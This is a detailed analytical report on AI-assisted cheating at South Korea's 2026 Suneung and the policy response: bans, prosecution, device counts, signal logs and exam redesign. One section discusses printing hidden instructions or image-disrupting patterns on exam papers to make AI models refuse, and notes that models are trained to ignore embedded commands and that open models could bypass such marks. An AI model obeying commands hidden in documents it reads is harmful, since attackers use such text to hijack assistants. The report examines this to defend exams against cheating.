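| November 2025 | 2026 | 2026–2035 | 0 and 9 |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027–2036 | 1 and 10 |

Under the old law, anyone whose cheating went undetected for a year escaped the ban completely. Many people would find that absurd, and it rewarded those who hid their equipment best.

But the clause would punish people very differently for the same cheating. Suppose two candidates used the same device in November 2025. A proctor caught one that day, and that candidate has now served a one-year ban and can sit the exam again. The police find the other in December 2026, and that candidate is banned until 2035. The second candidate kept an unfair advantage for longer, which may justify some difference in punishment.

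The date of discovery is also vague, and the choice of date could change the length of a ban by nine years. On 17 November police were already looking into anonymous online confessions. If they confirm one of those cases in December, the date of discovery could be the day they first read the post, identified its author or proved the cheating.

The Assembly could avoid most of these problems with a narrower rule that starts the old one-year ban when the authorities confirm the cheating, so that candidates would no longer benefit from hiding it. This would still be retroactive for past exams, but candidates would face the penalty they knew about when they cheated.

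### Is ten years too long?

Even a ban that applies only to future exams has to be proportionate. Article 37 of the constitution lets the state restrict a right only by law and only as far as necessary for national security, public order or the public welfare. The government's law-drafting manual derives a four-part test from this. A law must have a legitimate aim, use suitable means, restrict rights as little as possible, and do more good than harm.

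Protecting the exam is clearly a legitimate aim, and a longer ban is a plausible means. The dispute is about the other two parts. The lawyers in 강's report consider ten years excessive. A ban of three or five years might be enough, and the government has not published any evidence that ten years deters more cheats than five.

Cheating on the tax accountant exam carries a five-year ban under the Tax Accountant Act, and cheating on technical licence exams carries a three-year ban. *Korea to raise ban for AI cheaters on licensing exams* (Jung, 2026) reports that the labour ministry wants to raise the ban for technical licences to ten years, with a maximum prison term of five years. A ten-year Suneung ban would therefore match the ministry's proposal but be much longer than the existing bans for these other exams.

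A ten-year ban also harms Suneung takers more than people taking licensing exams. A 35-year-old banned from licensing exams may already have another job. Most people take the Suneung at about 18 and start university soon afterwards, so a ten-year ban covers nearly all the years in which they would normally study. Many are minors when they take the exam, and courts usually treat young people more leniently.

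A banned candidate could still get a degree by applying in the early round to departments that set no minimum Suneung grade, or by studying abroad. The ban's extension to universities' own tests would close some of the remaining routes.

The Constitutional Court has previously accepted severe limits on who can take an exam. Law school graduates have five years and five attempts to pass the bar exam, after which they are permanently barred from taking it. Baek reports in *Constitutional Court Rules "Restrictions on Bar Exam Eligibility Are Constitutional"* that the court unanimously upheld this limit in 2020. The graduates had done nothing wrong, so one might expect the court to accept a temporary ban on people who cheated.

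The court had much stronger doubts about the rule when it reviewed it again in 2026. Korean Law Demystified's *Still Constitutional* (2026) explains that a majority of the justices thought the limit unconstitutional because it made no exception for pregnancy, childbirth or serious illness. The limit survived because striking down a law takes six of the nine votes. That threshold helps the government, but the case also shows a risk of a fixed ten-year ban, which would treat a 17-year-old who photographed a single question in a panic the same way as someone who organised a ring and sold the answers.

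A ban of up to ten years would be easier to defend than a fixed ten-year ban, because the ministry could match the length to the case. It would also fit the reward scheme better. The president had promised a reduced penalty to cheats who name their accomplices, and the ministry has little to offer them if every ban must last exactly ten years. But lawyers would argue about the length of every ban, and families who can pay for good lawyers might get shorter ones.

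### Prosecution under the existing law

The state can prosecute cheats without the new law. Obstruction of official duties by deception was already a crime on 19 November, punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won (about $7,500). Police had used the charge against organisers of the phone ring in 2004. It carried the heaviest penalty that candidates in the 2026 exam faced, and applying it to them would not be retroactive.

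For tests run by a private university, the equivalent offence is obstruction of business by deception, which also carries up to five years in prison. 오 reports that police arrested a man in his twenties on suspicion of this offence at an essay test at Hanyang University in Seoul on 29 November.

To convict a Suneung candidate of this crime, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the candidate deliberately deceived officials and that the deception led those officials to do something wrong, such as awarding marks for answers the candidate had not worked out. Secretly breaking an exam rule is not necessarily enough. In a 2003 case about prisoners who had smoked and used a phone, the Supreme Court held that merely evading an official's watch is not this crime. In 2005 it found that a lawyer had committed the crime by smuggling phones to inmates on the pretext of legal visits, because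 even a conscientious guard could hardly have noticed the trick.

A camera disguised as an ordinary object looks more like the lawyer's trick than like a secret cigarette. A phone forgotten in a coat would not qualify, because the student did not intend to deceive anyone.

The timing of the discovery also matters, because the law does not punish an attempt at this offence. If a proctor stops a candidate in the middle of a paper, the defence can argue that the deception failed and officials did their job correctly. The hypothetical candidate whose connection failed might therefore avoid a conviction but still receive the ten-year ban. The ban would then be the main penalty, so courts would have more reason to look closely at its length.

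Candidates who go to trial may face far less than five years. Courts can send defendants under 19 to the juvenile system, which focuses on supervision and education, and can fine slightly older defendants instead of imprisoning them. For many of them, a ten-year ban from the Suneung would be harsher than the outcome in court.

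## What was found on exam day and in the investigations that followed?

On the evening of 19 November, the education ministry announced that 98 candidates had been caught with banned electronic devices. The count rose to 111 the next day and to 112 by 25 November, compared with 31 in 2025. As of 23 November, the ministry had not confirmed that any of these candidates had used AI.

### The day itself

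Candidates at a high school in central Seoul cooperated calmly with the checks, according to 이, though people outside the gates complained that the instructions had changed so late. Press photographs from Seoul show bags lined up in a school corridor, a proctor holding a metal detector, and a candidate's glasses lying on a desk. So staff at these schools were carrying out the plan the prime minister had announced two days earlier. The photographs do not show what happened in regions where schools had to find their own stickers.

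After the exam, candidates told reporters about the sleeve checks (방). The third phone alert was the most disruptive because it sounded at 14:57, seven minutes into the Korean history paper.

By 25 November, the ministry's report centre had received 29 complaints about proctors or the running of the exam. That is very few for half a million candidates, but the centre was for reporting cheats, so someone who lost their concentration when the alarm sounded had little reason to write to it.

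### How staff found the devices

*수능 전자기기 부정행위 111건…106건 시험 무효·5건 형사처벌 촉각* (김, 조 and 한, 2026) gives the fullest account of the 111 cases. The evening figures in the table come from *교육부 "수능 부정행위자 98명…시험중 스마트기기 활용 5건* (김, 2026), except for the 44, which is 98 minus the sum of the other rows.

| How staff found the device | Evening of 19 November | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Phone alert at 08:30 | 31 | 31 |
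| Phone alert at 14:21 | 11 | 11 |
| Phone alert at 14:57 | 7 | 12 |
| Checks of belongings, Wi-Fi detection and other means | 44 | 52 |
| Candidate was using the device | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 98 | 111 |

An education ministry official said the evening figure covered only the first four of the five periods (The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026)). That can't fully explain the 13 extra cases, because five of them came from the third alert, which ended long before the fourth period did, so some schools must have reported late.

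None of the 31 phones that rang at 08:30 had yet been used to cheat, because the Korean paper did not start for another ten minutes. Their owners may have forgotten them or may have been keeping them for later. The two afternoon alerts found another 23 phones, so the president's idea of sending further alerts at unannounced times worked. But some of the phones that rang were in bags in the corridor, where their owners could not reach them during a paper.

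The 52 other cases were just as mixed. One candidate used a phone at lunch. Another was found with wireless earphones on the way to the toilet, and a third had a pair in a pocket. In one school, staff traced a strong Wi-Fi signal to a bag in the corridor. The ministry was still sorting the devices by type on 20 November and had not classed all 106 cases outside the "in use" row as simple possession.

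### Why so many more than in 2025?

The ministry reported its fuller count to the National Assembly on 27 November. The final total of 474 cases includes every kind of violation, while the 98 cases from exam day involved only electronic devices. *올해 수능 부정행위 지난해보다 70% 증가했다* (서, 2026) puts the two figures side by side, which makes it look as if the number grew almost fivefold in a week.

| Type of violation | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
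|---|---|---|---|
| Smart devices | 31 | 112 | +81 |
| Simple electronic devices | 53 | 51 | −2 |
| Writing after the final bell | 102 | 127 | +25 |
| Breaking the fourth-period rules | 74 | 127 | +53 |
| Other, such as ignoring a proctor | 19 | 57 | +38 |
| Total | 279 | 474 | +195 |

The total is almost twice the average of 246 for the previous five exams. If about as many people sat the exam as in 2025, proctors caught one candidate in 1,040 for some violation and one in 4,400 with a smart device. The year before, they caught about one in 16,000 with a smart device.

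More than half of the increase came from violations that did not involve smart devices. Cases of writing past the bell, which hardly ever happen because of AI, rose by a quarter, and breaches of the fourth-period rules rose by 72%. The third alert sounded during the fourth period, but most of these breaches involved the inquiry papers, which began later. The most likely explanation is that more proctors than usual were on duty, watched more closely, and recorded things they might have let pass in a calmer year.

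A rough calculation shows how much of the rise in smart devices this could explain. All the other violations together went from 248 to 362, an increase of 46%. If smart-device cases had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 45. The alerts found 54, which leaves 13:

112 − (31 × 1.46) − 54 ≈ 13.

Wi-Fi detection and the extra corridor staff could easily account for 13 cases, though this estimate is rough because proctors might have found some of the ringing phones anyway. The number of candidates who carried a smart device may therefore not have increased. It may even have fallen, if the warnings persuaded some people to leave their devices at home and the checks caught a larger share of those who still brought them.

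The size of the increase depends on whether simple devices are counted along with smart ones. The combined number slightly less than doubled, from 84 to 163. The number of smart devices alone rose to 3.6 times its earlier level, which is the most dramatic figure in the table.

None of this shows how many devices went undetected. Nearly all the known ones rang, gave off a signal or were seen, but the top scorer in the tax accountant exam says he got through two stages with equipment his proctors didn't notice. The government could estimate the hidden number by thoroughly searching a random sample of candidates. If it searched 3,000 and found nothing, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one candidate in 1,000 had a hidden device (3 ÷ 3,000), or fewer than about 500 in the whole exam. The searches would have to be compulsory because cheats wouldn't volunteer, so the ministry would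 need the search powers it lacked in 2026.

### From five cases of use to six complaints

On 23 November the ministry filed criminal complaints in six cases, which 곽 (2026), in *올해 수능 부정행위 70% 급증, 스마트기기 적발 3.6배*, lists by type. They seem to correspond to the five cases of use announced on 20 November, plus one more:

| Device | 20 November | Complaints of 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses | 1, in use (South Chungcheong Province) | 1, in the candidate's possession |
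| Miniature camera | 1, with wireless earphones (Gyeonggi Province) | 1, photographing questions |
| Phone in the exam hall | 1, photographing questions (Seoul) | 1, in use |
| Phone in the toilet | 2, in use (Seoul and Gyeonggi) | 3, photographing questions |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

Four of the six complaints concern an ordinary phone. The glasses checks, button stickers and pencil rule were all aimed at disguised cameras and could not stop a candidate who took a phone to the toilet. The measures that kept phones away from candidates were the least novel, but they were probably more useful on the day.

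The changed description of the smart-glasses case could greatly affect the person concerned, because the bill before the Assembly sets a much shorter ban for possession alone than for use.

박 describes what allegedly happened in that case at a test site in Cheonan. During the mathematics paper, a candidate in their twenties copied numbers onto the answer sheet without working anything out, reached for the frame of their glasses, and went to the toilet twice. After the paper, the candidate lay slumped on the desk with a hood pulled down and hurriedly pushed something into a pocket. A suspicious proctor asked for the glasses, and the candidate calmly handed over an ordinary horn-rimmed pair.

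If this account is right, the morning inspection of glasses was not enough, because an inspection only covers the pair that the candidate shows. Proctors detected the case by noticing the candidate's behaviour. That is encouraging, since proctors at the tax accountant exam noticed nothing, but the Suneung proctors had spent the week hearing about AI glasses and knew what to look for.

Police questioned the candidate the same day on suspicion of obstructing official duties by deception. They were also examining the evidence and whether anyone had helped (정). According to early reports on 20 November, police were considering an arrest warrant, but the provincial police denied this within about an hour (오).

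In Gyeonggi, cyber investigators opened a case against a 20-year-old repeat test-taker over a camera and Bluetooth earphones. The candidate reportedly told them, "I prepared it because I was anxious" (안). This statement makes it hard to argue that the candidate had the equipment by accident, but it doesn't establish that the equipment worked or was connected to an AI model.

### No confirmed use of AI

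김 and colleagues report that at a briefing on 23 November, four days after the exam, neither AI use nor an exchange of answers had been confirmed in any of the five candidates' cases. The ministry's report to the Assembly on 27 November sorted the cases by device and place, and gave no number for AI. There were therefore no confirmed cases of AI-assisted cheating at the November 2026 Suneung.

This zero reflects the evidence available four days after the exam, and it could easily change. A photo of a question on a phone could have gone to an AI model, to a friend or to nobody. To find out, police have to examine the phone and perhaps get the AI company's records, which takes longer than counting devices. The government had prepared for a wave of AI-assisted cheating, but there was evidence of deliberate use in only six cases among about half a million candidates.

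The police count differs from the ministry's. Hong Seok-gi, head of the National Office of Investigation, said on 23 November that his officers were investigating four cases from the test sites (안, 2026, *경찰, 수능 스마트기기 부정행위 4건 본격 수사*). Police learned of them through calls to the emergency number, 112, which is unrelated to the count of 112 smart-device cases. The ministry was still filing its last complaints that day, so the four are probably among the six.

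### What a signal log is worth

The day after the exam, Prime Minister Han Sung-sook promised to "track down cases of cheating that went undetected at test sites", starting with the suspicious Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals that proctors had logged (Yi (2026), in *President calls for sweeping overhaul of national testing system*).

Such a log typically holds the time, the signal strength, and whatever name or address the device broadcasts. A hotspot that appears at 10:30, when the mathematics paper starts, and disappears at 12:10, when it ends, is more suspicious than one that runs all day in a flat across the road. Readings from several points in the corridor can also show roughly which room had the strongest signal.

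That still leaves a lot of people. Suppose the signal could have come from any of three full rooms, with 84 candidates between them, and suppose it really did come from a cheat. Investigators then look for a second clue, such as a score far above the candidate's earlier ones, that fits one innocent candidate in 50. It would fit the cheat and, on average, 1.7 of the other 83, so a candidate who matches is the cheat with a probability of only about 38%:

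1 ÷ (1 + 83/50) ≈ 0.38.

Another independent clue of the same strength raises the probability to 97%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the log makes other evidence much more useful by cutting half a million suspects to a few dozen. The log alone can't be used to identify which of them cheated. The calculation also assumes that someone cheated. If the signal came from earphones forgotten in a bag, the same clues would point to an innocent person with a surprisingly good score.

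A log is most useful when police already have a device. If they seize a phone after a tip-off and its hotspot name matches one in the log, they can show that the phone was switched on near the candidate's room during the exam. That would contradict a candidate who claims to have left it at home. This match can fail, because many phones change the address they broadcast to protect their owners' privacy. Wi-Fi traffic is also normally encrypted, so the log doesn't reveal what anyone sent.

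A signal is much more useful to staff during the exam than afterwards. The strong Wi-Fi signal on 19 November led them to a bag, and they could look for the device on the spot. By the next day, any device they had missed had left with its owner. Two days before the exam, 송 (2026) warned in *세무사 시험 수석 합격자의 AI 부정행위, 감독관 2명도 사후 점검도 놓쳤다* that radio detection would not be enough without other controls.

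Universities used detectors in this way at their own entrance tests on the weekend after the Suneung. The detectors picked up wireless earphones in some candidates' pockets as they walked from the waiting room to the exam room. The ministry classed these cases as simple possession. 곽 reports that by 25 November, 14 universities had held tests without a case of cheating with a smart device. But four days later, police made an arrest at a Hanyang University essay test.

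The figures that the ministry gave on 27 November have no category for cases found through the Suneung signal logs.

### Online posts and earlier exams

Police were checking nine online posts on 17 November and 19 by 23 November. The increase may be due more to attention than to cheating, since the tax accountant's story was in the news all week.

남 (2026) reports in *대구경찰, 'AI 부정행위' 온라인 자백글 4건 범죄 혐의 조사* that police in Daegu were looking at four such posts. Three were confessions about past licensing, civil service or similar exams, and the fourth was about the sale of miniature electronic equipment. Daegu police had received no complaints or requests to investigate over the 19 November Suneung.

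The inquiry President Lee had ordered into past exams also covered the November 2025 Suneung. The ministry asked education offices to keep the question papers and answer sheets from that exam in case police needed them (손). The allegations against the man with the perfect law school test score also involve that Suneung, and police began investigating them in earnest.

The request came too late for many papers because the one-year storage period had just ended. Jeong Sung-kook, an opposition lawmaker, blamed the ministry for poor oversight and told the education committee that 73 schools had destroyed their papers before the year was up. That is roughly one in 18 of the country's 1,300 or so test sites.

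The answer sheets are poor evidence because they don't show how students reached their answers. An investigation into the 2025 exam will depend mostly on witnesses, seized devices and whatever records AI companies still have.

The ministry's report centre has no closing date and accepts reports about any earlier Suneung (김), but the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission accepts reward claims only until 19 January.

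### The minister resigns

Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin resigned on 22 November, three days after the exam. The immediate problem was confusion over rules that had kept changing until the day before the exam, and his remark that he probably couldn't catch a cheat had not helped. CNN Indonesia's *Geger Kecurangan Ujian Pakai AI, Menteri Pendidikan Korsel Mundur* (2026) attributes his resignation to the AI cheating scandal. That is broadly true, but the ministry had not confirmed any case of AI-assisted cheating at the Suneung when he left.

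Vice Minister Choi Eun-ok became acting minister. She had publicly defended the exam-day measures from the start, so the resignation changed little about who was managing the response. But the ministry now had no permanent head while it was deciding on penalties, preparing to release the scores and getting a disputed ban through the Assembly.

She sounded more cautious than the cabinet had before the exam. On 27 November, when asked about the ten-year ban, she told the education committee that candidates who only had a device should be treated differently from those who used one to cheat. Members of both main parties pressed her for reliable measures before the next exam. Kim Moon-soo of the ruling Democratic Party relayed a concern that paying students 100 million won for reports would teach them the wrong values.

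### Scores on 11 December

The ministry said on 23 November that the investigations would not delay the release of scores on 11 December (김, 2026, *수능 성적 발표일(12월 11일) 미뤄질 가능성?*). Candidates caught cheating would not receive scores.

This was reasonable, because a few undetected cheats hardly affect anyone else's score. Suppose the ministry had wrongly left in all 474 violators, and every one of them had scored 100 in a subject with a mean of 65. With about 494,000 candidates, the mean would have been too high by

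35 × 474 ÷ 494,000 ≈ 0.03 points.

Wrongly awarded university places are harder to correct. A cheat found in March may already have taken another applicant's place, and an official said only that the ministry would consider such cases further. The headline *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건…대학 합격 예정자 답안도 전수 재검토* (정, 2026) announces a re-examination of the answers of all prospective university entrants. If this means the Suneung answer sheets, reviewers will find little evidence of cheating in them, since a correct digit looks the same however the candidate got it.

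Reporters also asked about candidates who had won a place in the early admission round and were later caught breaking the rules at the Suneung. Shin Jin-yong, who heads the ministry's university admissions policy division, said the outcome would depend on what they had done, and that the authorities should be careful about cancelling a place for simply possessing a banned item. This seems fair where the university didn't require a Suneung grade, because a phone left in a coat didn't affect the decision to admit the candidate.

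At least three candidates appear to have got full marks, judging by their own marking after the exam. In other years, newspapers interviewed perfect scorers about how they studied. This time the students and their parents did not want to be named, apparently for fear of baseless suspicion of cheating, and the education news outlet that tracks perfect scorers every year agreed not to identify them (박).

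## How might national exams be redesigned, and what do other countries do?

The day after the Suneung, President Lee told his senior aides that South Korea had to "revamp the national testing system quickly and completely, from A to Z", in Yi's translation. He asked officials to study other countries' responses, new technology, and suggestions from experts and the public. The order covers every exam in the public and private sectors.

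### 844 exams

Prime Minister Han chaired the first meeting of an interagency task force on 24 November. It covers professional and technical licences, the Suneung and hiring exams (안영국, 2026, *'AI 못 푸는 시험지'·전문 감독관 투입…국가시험 통폐합·과거 부정 전면 조사*). The labour ministry will write a plan for every stage of an exam, and had already promised one for the licensing system by the end of the year. The Suneung has no such deadline, but KICE normally holds mock exams in June and September, so any change that needs a trial before November 2027 has to be ready by the summer.

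On 25 November Lee's chief of staff, Lim Kwang-hyun, reviewed what ministries were doing about cheating in the 844 exams they oversee. The presidential office's task force will monitor the ministries and settle disputes over budgets, staff and laws, according to 문장원 (2026), in *임광현 "AI 활용 부정행위, 응시 제한 10년 입법 추진"*. Two more groups started work on 3 December, one for civil service exams and one set up by the ruling party.

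The first meetings produced a long list of ideas:

- Exam agencies would use their own test sites where possible, and put radio detectors, screening gates and cameras into rented ones.
- They would hire many more specialist proctors and limit proctors' personal liability.
- The government would merge similar exams, and a ban from one exam would extend to similar ones, according to 이데일리's *한 총리 “AI가 시험지 못풀게 해야…국가시험 유사시험 통폐합 검토”* (2026).
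- Agencies would keep exam materials for five more years, possibly in digital form.
- Exam papers would carry something that stops AI models from answering them.

The obvious reason for the wider ban is that the tax accountant exam's top scorer says he also cheated in the accountancy exam. Merging exams leaves fewer exam days to guard, but someone who cheats successfully once then gains access to more opportunities. Of the changes listed, storing papers for longer probably brings the most benefit for the effort. Many papers from the November 2025 Suneung were gone before anyone asked for them, and scans don't need physical storage space.

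Experts quoted by 염지윤 (2026) in *AI기술을 어떻게 완벽히 막나…"평가 방식 바꿔야"* say heavier penalties are unlikely to be enough. Courts have also been fairly lenient so far. In February, a candidate who used AI to look up answers during a technical licence exam was fined 3 million won (about $2,250).

### Searching everyone at the door

Screening gates find metal before the exam starts, when staff can still deal with it calmly. On 16 November the education ministry said that searching every candidate was unrealistic because there was too little time before the exam, according to 용윤신 (2026), in *"수능 '전파차단' 고민 필요…시험장 신체수색, 입실시간 한계"*. For body searches this is true. Gates are faster. If each of the 421 candidates at an average site took ten seconds, three gates would need about 23 minutes:

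421 × 10 seconds ÷ 3 ≈ 1,400 seconds.

The delays would come from people who set off the alarm. Lim's suggestion of letting in only permitted items would help, because candidates would carry less metal and proctors wouldn't have to recognise every new gadget. Compulsory searches of bags or bodies would still need a new law.

Metal detector gates detect belt buckles as well as cameras, so somebody has to check what set them off, and these checks can go badly wrong. In 2022, staff at a test centre in the Indian state of Kerala allegedly made girls take off their bras before the medical entrance exam because the bras contained metal. Police arrested several people, and the testing agency offered the girls a new exam.

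### Detecting signals or jamming them

A radio detector costs between 100,000 won (about $75) and 20 million won ($15,000), according to 윤 (2026), in *통신 끄고 0.1초 만에 전송…전파·반도체 탐지기도 속수무책인 이유[AI 커닝의 습격②]*. Full rooms of 28 would mean about 19,700 rooms for the Suneung, so one detector in each would cost

19,700 × 100,000 won ≈ 2 billion won, or

19,700 × 20 million won ≈ 394 billion won.

The upper figure is about $296 million for an exam held once a year. One expensive detector per site would cost about 26 billion won, but staff would have to carry it from room to room. Even good detectors miss some devices and pick up harmless ones. The task force has proposed detectors anyway, which seems reasonable for licensing exams, where an agency can use the same equipment every week.

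The government is leaning towards dropping the emergency phone alerts, according to 김민정 (2026), in *내년 수능 때는 재난 문자 안 간다...대신 정부가 선택한 '이것'*. It may therefore need detectors more in 2027. Critics had objected that such alerts are meant for life-threatening dangers. The three alerts exposed 54 phones in 2026, so dropping them without a replacement would make phones harder to find.

A jammer sends out radio noise so that devices can't connect, which can prevent cheating without anyone being accused. On 13 November, before the tax accountant confessed, 김종민 (2026), in *"AI 안경 컨닝 막을 최후의 보루"…시험장 무선통신 차단 필요성 급부상*, reported calls for jammers at licensing exams as a last line of defence. But the noise spreads beyond the school and can block a neighbour's emergency call. Inside, it can cut off a candidate's glucose monitor from the device that displays the readings. South Korean law rarely allows jammers,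 and the education ministry has called them unrealistic for the Suneung. A permanent test centre with walls that block radio signals would avoid much of the problem, but rebuilding 1,312 schools this way for a one-day exam isn't feasible.

### A paper that AI can't read

The most unusual proposal is to change the printed exam paper. 김민정 describes two versions. The paper could carry words or a mark that lead an AI model to recognise an exam and refuse to answer, or a pattern that people can't see but that interferes with how a model reads an image. The government may try this in the 2027 mock exams, though an education ministry official said nothing was settled.

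Such a pattern would be cheap to print but more expensive to test, because models process images differently and companies keep releasing new ones. The paper must also stay easy to read, including for candidates with poor eyesight.

A more basic problem with hidden instructions is that AI companies train their models to ignore commands buried in documents, because criminals use them to hijack AI assistants. The better this training works, the less likely a model is to follow a hidden instruction to refuse. The companies could make an exception for an agreed exam mark, just as many photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes when they detect a pattern of small circles. However, somebody who runs an open model privately could ignore the mark. A trial in June would also make the marked papers public, giving cheats five months to find a model that reads them.

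So the idea might stop careless cheats who use the best-known services. The government also plans a public competition for ideas. A sensible rule would let outsiders try to defeat each entry before half a million copies are printed.

### More versions, or a computer for everyone

The Korean, mathematics and English papers already come in two versions, so that candidates can't just copy a neighbour's answer numbers. More versions would make it harder to send one list of answers to a group, but would hardly affect someone who photographs their own paper, since the AI model would answer whichever version it received. Reordering the same questions takes little work. Writing different questions of equal difficulty takes much more, and candidates would argue about who got the hard ones. The task force's first proposals don't include extra versions.

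Computer-based testing goes further, because the software can give each candidate a different set of questions and record how long each answer takes. If a candidate spends the same 40 seconds on the easiest question and the hardest one, that is a reason to check for cheating. Candidates could still photograph the questions, since a screen is as easy to photograph as a page.

HRDK, the licensing agency, already has digital test centres, including one in Daegu. The Suneung is much harder to move to computers because everyone sits it at once. Half a million computers at an assumed 1 million won each would cost 500 billion won. Ten sittings would cut this to 50 billion won but would need ten papers of comparable difficulty. India's main engineering entrance exam works roughly this way, running over several days and ranking candidates within each session. This ranking is fair only if the sessions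 have equally strong candidates.

### Looking for scores that make no sense

Both groups that started on 3 December want to analyse unusual scores. The civil service group plans to do so in its own exams (박진영, 2026, *정부, ‘국가공무원 시험 AI 부정행위’ 막는다…관계 부처 협의체 가동*). The ruling party's committee wants to cover all national exams (박유빈, 2026, *與, 국가시험 전반 AI 부정행위 조사*). The software is cheap, and the agencies already have candidates' answers. A check might look for candidates who get hard questions right but easy ones wrong, or who score far above their mock exam results.

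The difficulty is the number of candidates. Take the 494,000 or so who sat the November 2025 Suneung, and assume that one in 10,000 cheated, or about 49 people. Assume too that the check catches 40 of them and wrongly flags only one honest candidate in 1,000. It would flag 494 innocent people, and the chance that a flagged candidate had cheated would be

40 ÷ (40 + 494) ≈ 7.5%.

Running the check separately on six papers would make this worse. If false alarms on the papers were independent, about 3,000 innocent candidates would come under suspicion at least once. They would disproportionately be students who had improved late in the year, for example by mastering calculus in October.

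For about half of its flags to be correct, the check could flag only about 40 innocent people, or one in 12,000. No agency has published an error rate for the method it plans to use.

The same check is more practical in a small exam. Among the 16,856 people who took the tax accountant exam's introductory tax law paper, it would flag about 17 honest candidates and one or two cheats. A flagged candidate would be no more likely to have cheated than in the Suneung, but investigators could review every case by hand. For the Suneung, a flag could at most justify checking the candidate's question paper for working, which is another reason to keep the papers.

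Other checks compare candidates with each other. *Catching Cheating Students* (Levitt and Lin, 2015) compared students' answers in a science course at an American university and found strong evidence that at least a tenth of them had copied. Shared wrong answers were a better sign of copying than shared right ones, so the method is of little use for catching candidates who use AI models that make no mistakes.

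### Essays, interviews and apprenticeships

In August, months before the scandal, the National Education Commission, a state body for long-term education policy, gave Lee a plan to consider written answers and fixed grade thresholds for the Suneung. The experts in *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung, 2026) doubt that this would stop AI-assisted cheating, since a model can also write essays. Two cases from October support their doubt. Yonsei University caught a candidate with smart glasses at an essay test, and the University of Seoul filed criminal complaints against two candidates.

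Essays have a modest advantage over numerical answers. They take longer to copy out, and a sentence that a candidate can't explain is better evidence of cheating than a correct number.

Song Ki-chang, chancellor of Sungsan Hyo University, also thinks that marking so many written answers by hand would be virtually impossible, while AI markers would reward conventional ones. The first point is too strong. With two markers and ten minutes per essay, half a million candidates would need

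500,000 × 2 × 10 minutes ≈ 167,000 hours.

Two thousand teachers could do that marking in about ten working days. French teachers mark more than half a million philosophy essays every June. Consistency is the greater worry, because Korean families already dispute single points, and two teachers marking in good faith can easily differ by more than one point.

South Korea could also make the Suneung a basic qualification and let universities use their own tests to choose students. If students only needed to pass the Suneung, they would have less reason to cheat for a perfect score. But the competition would move to the university tests, where candidates have already used smart glasses, and Jung notes that families might spend even more on private tuition.

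Interviews are harder to cheat in because the examiner can ask candidates to explain their answers. Interviewing every Suneung candidate for half an hour would take 1,000 panels about a month, so follow-up interviews could work only for a small group, such as candidates already implicated by other evidence. Interviews also penalise nervous candidates, and someone who cheated in November may have learned the subject by January. Officials have not proposed them for the Suneung. Seoul National University, which already interviews applicants, planned to give them disposable gowns to cover their clothes.

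The prime minister's and labour ministry's task forces are considering practical tests for licences and something close to an apprenticeship, in which companies or current licence holders vouch for a newcomer's skills. An official quoted by 김민정 said the era of multiple-choice knowledge questions was ending. Watching someone do the job is good evidence that they can do it. But existing tax accountants have an interest in keeping out competitors, and family connections don't affect the result of a written exam.

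### China, India and Japan

Lee asked for a review of foreign practice. Other countries use signal detection, jamming, tools to spot AI glasses and limits on AI answers, but each method has problems with accuracy, interference or cost, according to *'안티 AI 커닝' 기술 속속 등장…전파차단부터 AI 답변 봉쇄까지* (남궁경, 2026).

China relies mainly on entrance screening and video monitoring to prevent cheating in the gaokao, its university entrance exam. Candidates pass through gates that check for electronic devices. In June 2025, when 13.35 million people were registered for the exam, several provinces also used AI software to monitor live video for whispering or repeated glances. Some AI companies stopped their tools from answering questions about photos during exam hours. A candidate who cheats with a device can be banned for up to three years, and since 2015 people who organise cheating have faced up to seven years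 in prison.

It is hard to tell how well this works, because the authorities usually report that the exam went smoothly and can't count the cheating they missed. In 2021 a candidate in Wuhan got a phone past the checks, photographed the mathematics paper and uploaded it to a homework app. The authorities traced the candidate through the upload.

India's medical entrance exam, which about 2.2 million people took in May 2025, has body searches, fingerprint checks, jammers and a dress code that forbids large buttons. These rules resemble those in Korea, where candidates have peeled stickers off their coats. But these measures do not guard against leaks like the one in 2024, the exam's worst recent failure, when thieves photographed the paper on the morning of the exam and candidates learned the answers before they went in. Investigators identified about 155 people who had benefited.

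A law that took effect that June punishes organised cheating with five to ten years in prison, but leaves exam authorities to discipline candidates under their own rules. South Korea's bill focuses far more on candidates.

Some Indian states have gone further than jamming and cut mobile internet across whole districts during recruitment exams to prevent cheating. In September 2024 a court in Jharkhand ordered the state not to do this again without the court's permission. A shutdown stops people from working, making payments and calling for help, and most of the people affected aren't taking the exam.

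Japan's Common Test is the closest match for the Suneung. It has about half a million applicants each January, and supervision is relatively light. In 2022 a candidate photographed the world history paper and sent it to tutors through a website. Since 2023, proctors have told all candidates to take out their phones, switch them off and put them in their bags at the same time. This costs nothing and stops candidates from breaking the rules by forgetting to switch off their phones, but anyone who intends to cheat can ignore the instruction.

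Japan has also had some success in detecting cheating with records other than scores. In 2025 the organiser of Japan's TOEIC English test voided the results of 803 people after police arrested a man suspected of passing answers to others. Many of the 803 had registered with addresses that matched or resembled his. That is a much stronger clue than a high mark, but it can only expose people who cheat together.

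The tutors in the 2022 case helped to expose the candidate once they realised they had answered exam questions. Two years later, a candidate used smart glasses to photograph a Waseda University entrance paper and asked for answers on social media, and someone who had replied told the university. Both candidates had asked people, who could become suspicious. An AI model would have answered the questions, and nobody would have alerted the university unless the AI company had checked for cheating.
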